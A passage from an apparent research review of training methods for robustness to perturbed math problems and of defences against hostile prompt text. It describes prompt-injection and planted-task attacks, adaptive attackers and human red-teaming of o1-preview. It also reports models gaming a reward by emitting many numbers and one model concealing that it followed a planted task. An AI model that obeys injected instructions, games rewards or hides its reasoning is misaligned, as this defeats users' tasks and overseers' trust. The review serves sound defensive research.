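*Beyond the Answer Key* (August 2026), a related study, shows that fine-tuning can improve a model's accuracy on one type of solution but not on others. Models in the study judge whether the steps of a written solution are valid after somebody has perturbed them. Fine-tuning raised GPT-OSS 20B's overall accuracy from 54% to 77%. On solutions that were still valid, accuracy rose from 24% to 95%, as the model learned to stop rejecting those that looked unusual. If the test's three types of solution were equally common,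 as other scores in the study imply, accuracy on the other two types, labelled incorrect and tricky, stayed at about 68%.

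## Does reinforcement learning on perturbed problems work better?

Unlike fine-tuning on written solutions, reinforcement learning needs only the correct final answer to each problem. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each problem several times. A program gives each solution a reward R of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The credit for a solution is then

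A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose six of eight solutions to Natalia's problem reach the correct answer, 72. Each correct solution gets a credit of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes every token of the correct solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

Perturbed problems suit this method when a program can compute their answers, because nobody has to write new solutions. Perturbation can also make an easy problem useful again. If all eight solutions are right, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing, but if a distractor makes two of them wrong, the credits are no longer zero and the model can learn from the problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the answer key is the method's weak point, because the credit depends on it.

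### Ordinary training also raises scores on perturbed problems

In *Predictable GRPO* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary GSM8K problems raised accuracy on the perturbed problems of GSM-Plus from 25.6% to 40.3% for DeepSeek-7B and from 9.1% to 20.3% for Nemotron-4B. A method that trains on perturbed problems therefore has to beat ordinary training with the same budget. Matching the budget matters because *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several well-known gains shrank or disappeared once budgets, prompts and dataset versions were the same.

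A method that does better in that comparison may still not be a defence, because a more accurate model doesn't always lose less accuracy under perturbation. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of OLMo-2-7B with and without reinforcement learning on correct answers. The version trained with reinforcement learning did better on clean questions but was generally less robust when the prompt also contained an unrelated task.

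### Seirênes: one model writes misleading hints and solves problems despite them

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained a single model to do both jobs. For each problem, the training loop has three stages:

1. The model solves the original problem eight times.
2. Under a different prompt, the same model writes two hints that sound plausible but lead away from the correct answer.
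3. The model solves the problem eight more times with each hint added. The correct answer stays the same.

Every solution earns 1 or 0 for its final answer, with or without a hint. A hint earns the fall in the success rate that it causes:

reward for hint = success rate without it − success rate with it.

If the model solves a problem six times out of eight without a hint and three times out of eight with it, the hint's reward is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. If the model solves the problem only once in eight attempts without a hint, no hint's reward can exceed 0.125. The reward therefore favours hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve. All three stages update the same weights, so the hints change as the solver improves.

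The hints are typically half-true mathematics. One problem involves reading a number's digits in the smallest base that allows them, so 72 is read in base 8 and becomes 58. The task is to count the numbers below 1,000 that keep their value. The answer is 279, made up of the single-digit numbers and all longer numbers that contain a 9. The hint was to count only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2. A solution printed as an example of a misled one described the hint as incorrect, but left out the numbers 1 to 8 and gave 271. The hint may not have caused that mistake.

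Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model also lowered the accuracy of much larger models. Across seven sets of advanced problems, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 39.6% to 35.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4% to 73.2%.

### How much did the misleading hints add?

Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on competition problems from two public collections, DAPO-Math-17K and OpenR1-Math. The table shows average accuracy without hints on seven sets of competition and other advanced problems. The middle column shows ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget and, for Qwen3-4B, gives the better of the two versions they tried.

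| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

The paper's headline gains of 7.2 to 10.2 points compare the trained models with the same models before training. The gains over ordinary training are 3.8 to 5.5 points. The test problems were unperturbed, so these are improvements in general accuracy.

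Seirênes samples 24 solutions per problem instead of the usual eight, and the extra samples alone could improve training. Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary training with 24 solutions per problem, on the same hardware and for the same 40 hours. Seirênes still finished with the highest accuracy on the 2025 AIME, although that competition has only 30 problems.

Writing new hints throughout training also helped. Hints written once in advance improved on ordinary training, but less than new ones did, even when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. The fixed hints had less effect as the solver improved. Hints the model had written in advance lowered its success rate by more than 5 points on 8.7% of training steps in the first half of the run and 3.9% in the second. For new hints, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%, so even these had a fairly mild effect on most steps.

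### Did the protection carry over to other perturbations?

The group tested Qwen3-4B on perturbations it had not trained on. The first two rows of the table show accuracy on MATH-Perturb's modified competition problems. The other rows show how many points of accuracy were lost when Gemini 3 Flash added distractors to grade-school problems (GSMIR) and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The table also includes SAGE, a method that trains with helpful hints.

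| Test | Before training | SAGE | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, simple: accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| MATH-Perturb, hard: accuracy | 73.9% | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| GSMIR: loss | 2.96 | 4.34 | 3.05 |
| MMLU (academic subjects): loss | 9.39 | 7.54 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science): loss | 19.03 | 19.62 | 16.21 |

The higher scores on MATH-Perturb don't establish greater robustness. Seirênes also made the model better at unperturbed competition problems, and Zhang and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the original versions of the MATH-Perturb problems, so we can't tell whether perturbation lowers its accuracy by less than before. The 5.2-point gain on the hard set is only about 1.5 standard errors on 279 problems, if we treat the two scores as independent.

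Training did not reduce the drop in score on GSMIR, the only grade-school test, but the model had lost only 3 points before training, which left little room for improvement. Robustness improved most clearly on the two sets of multiple-choice questions, where the drops shrank by 4.5 and 2.8 points, though those questions test knowledge more than arithmetic.

These tests also leave out the model given ordinary training with the same budget, so it is unclear whether the misleading hints reduced the losses or ordinary training would have done the same. SAGE is an imperfect substitute because the group used a released version, which may have had a different training budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training with helpful hints may make a model more likely to rely on added text, which would fit SAGE's larger loss on GSMIR.

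### SCAPO: less credit for unstable tokens

Ordinary GRPO gives every token of a solution the same credit, even if some of them depend on accidents of wording. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (SCAPO), used perturbed problems to adjust that credit. Before training, GPT-5.5 wrote four versions of each problem, none of which changed the answer. One original asks, "What is the smallest odd number with four different prime factors?" The answer is 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 1155. The four versions are:

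- a paraphrase, with "that has four distinct prime factors"
- a misspelling, "diferent"
- an irrelevant setting, "During a classroom warm-up"
- a meaningless addition, "[tag: mx93q]"

The model solves only the original. A program then keeps the solution fixed and checks how likely the model would have been to write each token after each of the four perturbed versions. The drift of a token is

d = |p₀ − p₁| / ((p₀ + p₁)/2),

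where p₀ is its probability after the original problem and p₁ its probability after a perturbed one. Suppose that "Therefore" has a probability of 0.60 after the original and 0.40 after the misspelt version. Its drift is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. If a digit of 1155 goes from 0.98 to 0.97, its drift is only about 0.01.

SCAPO standardises the drifts, averages them over the four versions and compares each token with the others in the same group of solutions. It deducts a little credit from tokens that are less stable than average and gives no bonus to more stable ones. If the solution has a credit of 0.58 and "Therefore" is three standard deviations less stable than average, its credit falls to 0.58 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.55. The stable digit keeps the full 0.58. In a wrong solution with a credit of −1.73, the same deduction gives −1.76. SCAPO makes this adjustment only during the first fifth of training,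 then continues with ordinary GRPO.

Before training, numbers drifted about 0.4 times as much as the average token, while words such as "however" and "check" drifted 2.7 times as much. An unstable token isn't necessarily a mistake, since a solution can use "therefore" or "so" equally well. Still, the choice of tokens to penalise seems to matter. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, SCAPO raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 12.6% to 17.7%. When Pan and colleagues shuffled the same penalties among the tokens of each solution, accuracy reached only 13.7%. When they instead used drifts from perturbations that changed the answer, it was 11.7%.

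The group also used drift without training, by preventing a 4-billion-parameter model from choosing high-drift tokens as it wrote. Accuracy on 1,000 competition problems rose from 15.8% to 30.0%. Part of this gain may come from making the model's choices less random, because unlikely tokens can easily have a high relative drift. Comparing the method with ordinary sampling at lower randomness would help to separate the two effects.

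### Higher accuracy but a larger loss

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-Math-17K. They gave GRPO the same original problems and number of training steps as SCAPO, but no perturbed versions. SCAPO's extra calculations took only 1.8% of its running time on the larger model, so the comparison is close to one with equal budgets.

They then tested the models on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, on versions with distractors in the style of GSM-NoOp, and on ThinkBench, another set of perturbed versions. The last column is calculated from their scores.

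| Model and training | Original AIME | ThinkBench version | With distractor | Loss from distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 22.1% | 22.6% | 20.6% | 1.5 points |
| 4B, SCAPO | 27.7% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 4.1 points |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 7.7% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 1.6 points |
| 1.7B, SCAPO | 11.9% | 12.0% | 8.4% | 3.5 points |

Models trained with SCAPO solved more problems than those trained with GRPO in every column, but they lost more accuracy when the problems contained a distractor. Normalised accuracy was 85% with SCAPO and 93% with GRPO for the larger model, and 71% and 79% for the smaller one. With only 90 original problems, the larger losses could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that SCAPO made the models more robust to distractors. The ThinkBench results show no consistent change in robustness either.

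SCAPO's advantage in general accuracy is also smaller against the best alternatives. Two other reinforcement learning variants, trained without perturbed problems, came within 2.3 points of it on AIME for the larger model and 1.9 points for the smaller one. A user who wants more correct answers might still choose SCAPO, since it also had the highest accuracy on the perturbed versions.

### RIDE: problems rewritten to be harder

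Perturbation can also supply new training problems without any change to the learning method. *Harder Is Better* (2026) adds background stories, abstract terms or nested sub-problems while keeping the original answer. No new answer key is needed, but training can reward a model for memorising the old answers. *Question Begets Question* (2026) prevents this by requiring every new competition problem to have a different answer from its source problem.

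Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, trained a model to make problems harder. They first gave 2,000 advanced problems to 35 language models and estimated each problem's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)),

where θ is the ability of the model and d is the difficulty of the problem. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. When the problem is one unit harder, it is 27%. The group used these estimates to train a program that predicts which of two problems is harder. They then trained a rewriting model, based on Qwen3-8B, with rewards for harder problems and for ones that GPT-5-mini judged correct.

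The original problem in one example is to find how many draws of 10 marbles from a bag of 100, with the marbles put back after each draw, give a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The rewritten problem raises the target to 99% and requires particular approximations, which changes the answer from 76 to 93. Such changes may make a problem harder as well as less familiar in wording, so training on them can improve a model without making it less sensitive to wording.

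The answer keys need careful checking, because GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of the rewriting model's unfiltered output correct. After DeepSeek-V3.1 removed faulty problems, about 10,000 remained for training. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised 2025 AIME scores from 10% to 20% for Qwen3-0.6B in its thinking mode, from 6.7% to 13.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 13.3% to 20% for Gemma3-4B.

The test had only 30 problems, so these gains are three, two and two extra correct answers. Together, they come to about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the results as independent. The group compared the trained models only with the same models before training. It didn't train any model on the original problems with the same budget, so the gains could come from the extra training rather than from rewriting the problems. It also didn't test whether the trained models lost less accuracy under perturbation.

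### ReverseMath: the old answer becomes a given

In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated new problems by hiding one number in an existing problem and supplying the original answer. Natalia's problem might become "Natalia sold some clips in April and half as many in May, 72 in total. How many did she sell in April?" The answer is the hidden number, 48. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the problem and checks that it has a single solution and doesn't reveal the hidden number. A program then compares the solution with that number.

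This is the only one of the four methods that trained on grade-school problems. The group took 1,000 problems from GSM8K and added a reversed version of each. For comparison, they trained the same models on only the 1,000 originals, using each one twice to keep the amount of training data equal. The table gives average accuracy for four models (Llama3.2-3B, Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B), calculated from the published scores.

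| Test | Before training | Originals repeated | Originals and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.3% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| MGSM (GSM8K problems in several languages) | 30.5% | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 30.2% | 30.5% | 31.5% |
| AgentCoMa (arithmetic with common sense) | 16.4% | 16.0% | 17.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Training on reversed problems gave better results than training on repeated ones in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and test, by the published scores (the paper counts 17), but the gains were small. On GSM8K, three of the four models did slightly better with repeated problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that working backwards teaches skills that transfer to harder mathematics. But any new problems might help more than copies. GSM8K has thousands of other training problems, and testing 1,000 of those as an alternative would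 have shown whether reversal adds anything beyond variety.

In the same paper, the four models averaged 48.3% on GSM8K and 40.1% on its reversed version before training. The group did not test them on the reversed version again after training, so the results don't show whether training narrowed this gap. All the published scores after training are for ordinary problems and measure only general accuracy.

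### Other routes to robustness on grade-school problems

*AbstRaL* (2025) provides more direct evidence of robustness on grade-school problems. Its method uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to separate a problem's abstract structure from its story and then use symbolic tools. For Natalia's problem, the abstract form could be x + x/2. The paper reports that accuracy fell less on versions of GSM8K with changed numbers or added distractors. The symbolic tools may explain part of this improvement, since writing code also reduced calculation errors in Długosz and colleagues' experiments.

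Changing the form of the solution can help even when the training data contains few distractors. In *DAGGER*, a model writes the calculation as a graph that marks irrelevant quantities as distractors. The model became more robust even though its supervised training data averaged 0.21 distractors per problem, far fewer than the test problems. *DAGGER* predicts that adding more distractors to the training data would improve the results further, but does not test this.

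## Do defences hold when the added text is hostile?

A sentence about badges that Natalia's brother sold is a distractor. It can lead a model to a wrong answer, but it contains no argument for one. Hostile text is text that an attacker has chosen because it makes models fail. It may be an argument that the answer is 96, an instruction to do a different task, or a harmless-looking sentence that caused errors when the attacker tried it.

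Irrelevant text alone barely lowers some recent models' accuracy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open models logic puzzles that need a fixed chain of four deductions, and added rules irrelevant to the solution. Most models stayed accurate with 32 added rules, and GPT-OSS (20B) made no mistakes even with 128. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 added rules.

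Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, studied text that falls between distractors and hostile text. They used an automated search to find sentences that cause errors when added to any mathematics problem, then tested three of them on 225 problems. The table shows how many times more often two models erred with each sentence than without it.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's output |
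|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| A piece of trivia | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| A question suggesting a number | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Rajeev and colleagues conclude that suggesting a number does the most harm. That holds for R1, but the smaller model was more vulnerable to the advice than to the suggested number. The trivia had no effect on R1.

The widely quoted tripling of errors may be mostly chance. A problem counts as a failure if any of the three added sentences leads to a wrong answer. This happened on 4.5% of problems for R1, whose normal error rate is 1.5%. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, three independent attempts with no added text would produce at least one error on 4.4% of problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, close to the reported 8.0%.

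### Training a model to resist false arguments

Text that openly argues for a wrong answer can do far more damage. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) asked models to add two small numbers after reading a passage that argued for a wrong sum. One language model wrote the passages, and the researchers kept those that made another model give the intended wrong answer.

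Such passages worked on every model tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2, although the Claude models were the most resistant. Larger versions of PaLM 2 were not clearly more robust than smaller ones. Making a model give one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as making it err at all. The prompts required an immediate answer, with no working, which probably made models more likely to repeat what they had just read.

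The group then used reinforcement learning to train a small version of PaLM 2 to resist hostile text. The reward was 1 if the correct sum appeared anywhere in the response and 0 otherwise. Some smaller models exploited this reward by writing many numbers, but this one learned to give only the correct answer in most cases.

Freeman and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training settings. Ten made the model resistant to hostile text, four left it easy to mislead, and one ruined its arithmetic. The table compares the average accuracy of the first two groups, calculated from the published scores.

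| Test | Hardened (10 settings) | Not hardened (4 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with arguments, 95% of them for a wrong answer | 97% | 10% |
| Word problems without distractors | 95% | 98% |
| Word problems with distractors | 49% | 57% |

Training therefore removed nearly all the errors that false arguments caused, but showed no sign of helping with distractors. Freeman and colleagues also report that accuracy on word problems did not change during training. Rejecting a false claim about 2 + 2 and working out which quantities matter in a story seem to be separate skills, at least for this model.

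The hardened model also remained vulnerable to some new attacks. The group wrote several by hand, and nearly all of them worked less well after training. Repeating a false answer a few times had been enough to make the model accept it, but after training this took thousands of copies. However, one pseudo-philosophical argument worked about as well as before. Changing a few characters at the end of the prompt could also make a failed attack succeed or a successful one fail, so the model had partly learned the format of its training prompts.

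After about 1,000 training steps, the model's ability to copy short sequences from two examples collapsed, even though it was still improving slightly at resisting false arguments. The group therefore used a version from step 800 for the tests with hand-written attacks.

### Having a second model revise the answer

Freeman and colleagues also tested an in-context defence, a self-checking loop with a single round of revision. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, received the question, the first model's answer and six rules. The rules included ignoring confusing details and relying on its own knowledge when the text contradicted it. PaLM 2-L then repeated the answer or corrected it.

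This raised the untrained small model's accuracy almost to that of the hardened model, without training the model or collecting attacks. The method requires an extra call to a larger model for every question, so answers take longer.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from checking, because PaLM 2-L might have done as well by answering the questions itself under the same rules. PaLM 2-L also read the hostile passage as part of the question, so an attacker could write text aimed at the reviser. Freeman and colleagues describe no attacks designed for the two models together.

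Adding the reviser to the hardened model lowered its accuracy, and the group could not explain why. One possible reason is that a good solver leaves the reviser few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. For example, if the reviser corrected 80% of wrong answers but spoiled 5% of right ones, it would raise a solver's accuracy from 10% to 81.5% but lower a better solver's from 97% to 94.6%.

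The rules also suit simple sums better than word problems. A model can answer 2 + 2 from prior knowledge, but only the story gives the number of clips Natalia sold in April, so prior knowledge won't help if an attacker adds a false figure.

### Tasks planted in the prompt

Some attacks give the model something else to do instead of arguing for a wrong answer. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* planted an unrelated task in the prompt, along with an instruction that conflicted with the real task. The planted tasks ranged from simple arithmetic to logic puzzles and AIME problems. The study also tested hostile commands without an extra task. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

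| Model | Nothing added | Simple arithmetic | AIME problem | Logic puzzle | Command only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 74.4% | 95.7% | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1% | 2.2% | 1.4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 87.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.4% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.4% | 21.0% | 28.9% | 13.2% | 6.0% |
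| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 91.2% | 8.3% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 8.1% |

The study attributes the losses to distracted reasoning, but much of the problem seems to be that models follow the wrong instruction. For the four models that lost the most, a command alone did at least as much damage as a command with a task. The difficulty of the planted task made no consistent difference. DeepSeek-R1 lost over 90 points, while a much smaller model trained on its output lost about 20.

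The average loss was 60.4 points when the planted text came at the end of the prompt, 52.5 in the middle and 48.7 at the start. The study's interpretation is that models tend to give too much weight to the most recent instruction. Its summary gives a loss of up to 60%, which understates the worst cases because it is close to the average for text at the end.

The final answer may not reveal the attack. A language model judged that 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses followed the planted task in their reasoning but concealed this in the final answer.

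### Training models to ignore planted tasks

The same study trained four open models to resist these attacks. Its training data contained about 5,100 good responses to prompts with planted tasks, for supervised fine-tuning, and about 1,500 pairs of a good and a bad response. The pairs were for preference training, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_good − Δ_bad)).

Here Δ is the change in the log-probability of a response since preference training began, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when training makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one.

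The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 before and after both stages of training. The scores under attack are averages over three kinds of planted task.

| Model | Nothing added: before, after | Under attack: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.4%, 93.2% | 28.3%, 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.4%, 93.2% | 42.8%, 89.1% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 91.2%, 91.2% | 37.5%, 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 87.2%, 89.0% | 77.9%, 81.7% |

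Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a general improvement in mathematics can't explain the gains. Qwen3-8B's accuracy under attack was 75.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 27.7% after preference training alone. Nearly all the protection therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses. Even after both stages, the attack still lowered the model's accuracy by 17 points.

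In the paper's tables, Qwen3-8B's scores of 4.9% and 57.8% are for MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The paper's conclusion reports them as a rise on AIME due to training, but AIME only supplied some of the planted tasks. The 4.9% is also the score after preference training alone, not the untrained model's score, which was about 4.5%. With nothing added, the fully trained model scored 82.1%, so the attack still lowered its score by 24 points.

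The evaluation was easier than a real attack would be. Training covered every kind of planted task and all three positions. The test used three of those kinds, always in the middle of the prompt, although text at the end does more damage. Nobody searched for new text that would break the trained models.

Such training can also teach a model to recognise attacks by their wording rather than their intent. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested several defences on two base models and found that the defended models often did this. In a word problem, such a model might disregard a legitimate sentence like "Ignore the clips that she gave to her sister." No test covered here has measured how often models make this mistake.

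### Can longer reasoning protect the answer?

Another defence is to let the model reason for longer, without training it on any attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini. The models had to solve addition, multiplication and competition problems. They had instructions to ignore any text between two markers, and the attacker controlled that text. The attacker tried to make the model answer with a fixed wrong number, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

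Some attacks were fixed in advance and consisted of many examples with wrong answers. Others were adaptive, written by a language model that had up to 25 attempts and received feedback on each failure. The fixed attacks succeeded more often when they were longer, but at any given length, their success rate fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer. The adaptive attacks broadly followed the same pattern.

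A published example shows how the extra reasoning can help. The planted text repeatedly gave 42 as the answer to multiplication problems. In its reasoning, the model raised the possibility of following this pattern, identified the text as part of the section it had to ignore, and multiplied 66 by 53 to get the correct answer, 3,498.

The markers make this test unusually favourable, because nothing in an ordinary word problem separates a hostile sentence from the rest of the story. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but that the model must first be able to tell instructions from data.

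They also found several exceptions:

- Longer reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. To answer with seven times the correct number, the model has to solve the problem and then follow the false instruction, which it couldn't do with very little reasoning.
- Some attacks made the model reason less. They worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could detect them by looking for unusually short reasoning.
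- Very long reasoning could be unproductive. At every setting but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than in cases of median length. This may partly be because the hardest cases take the longest.
- Attackers with access to the model's internals could optimise its numerical inputs directly. Longer reasoning usually helped here too, but without limits on these inputs, the success rate soon approached 100%. Users of a commercial model don't have this access.
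- When the rules themselves were ambiguous, as with some requests for harmful information, longer reasoning gave little or no protection.

Ambiguity could matter in arithmetic too. With some distractors in the style of GSM-NoOp, it is unclear whether the added remark should affect the answer, and longer reasoning may not resolve this.

### Tests of longer reasoning on other models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using instructions planted in general tasks rather than arithmetic. As in OpenAI's test, the prompt told the model not to follow such instructions. They cut off reasoning at a set limit or prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the planted instructions to ignoring about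 75%.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. By that measure, robustness for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple lower bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens is harmful is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

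If p is 0.01%, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The argument matters when the reasoning could reveal a secret or trigger an action. It matters less for arithmetic, where a model can generate a wrong number and then discard it without harming the final answer.

Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy when the added text is harmless. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on simple counting questions with distractors, and most became less accurate as they reasoned longer. When the models chose how long to reason, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 showed this pattern, while OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable. Sometimes a model was distracted at first, considered a simpler answer and then returned to the distractor. In the hostile tests, models were told what to ignore, but here they had to decide for themselves, which may explain the different results.

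The benefit may also depend on the model's initial robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning protects models more if they already have some robustness, for example from training on attacks. That is a reason to test training and longer reasoning together, which none of these arithmetic experiments did.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine frontier reasoning models over several messages. Most resisted better than ordinary instruction-trained models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. A defence based on the model's confidence in its answers failed because long reasoning made the models overconfident. Random confidence values worked better than those the method extracted.

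### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A defence can overfit to the attacks used in training, and an attacker can adapt the text to whatever still works. The hardened PaLM 2 model resisted almost all the machine-written arguments, but one hand-written argument still worked about as well as before training.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker, as they did in MathAttack's search. If each new hostile passage has a 1% chance of misleading a defended model, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed on 22% of questions. An attacker who learns from earlier failures could succeed more often.

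MathAttack seems to have rerun its search against the defended model, and Seirênes adapts the attack during training by writing new hints as the solver improves. OpenAI's attacker, which had 25 attempts, also adapted to the model it was attacking. The test of planted tasks did not adapt its added text, so its 76% for Qwen3-8B is better read as an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who does.

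Zaremba and colleagues compared old and new attacks directly, though for rules on harmful content rather than arithmetic. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break these rules without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They then tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of attacks from other levels | Average attempts per new successful attack |
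|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (longest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The top three levels look almost equally robust against reused attacks, but finding a new attack took about 40% more attempts at level 5 than at levels 3 and 4. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the effort testers needed, but they still found 20 successful prompts at every level.
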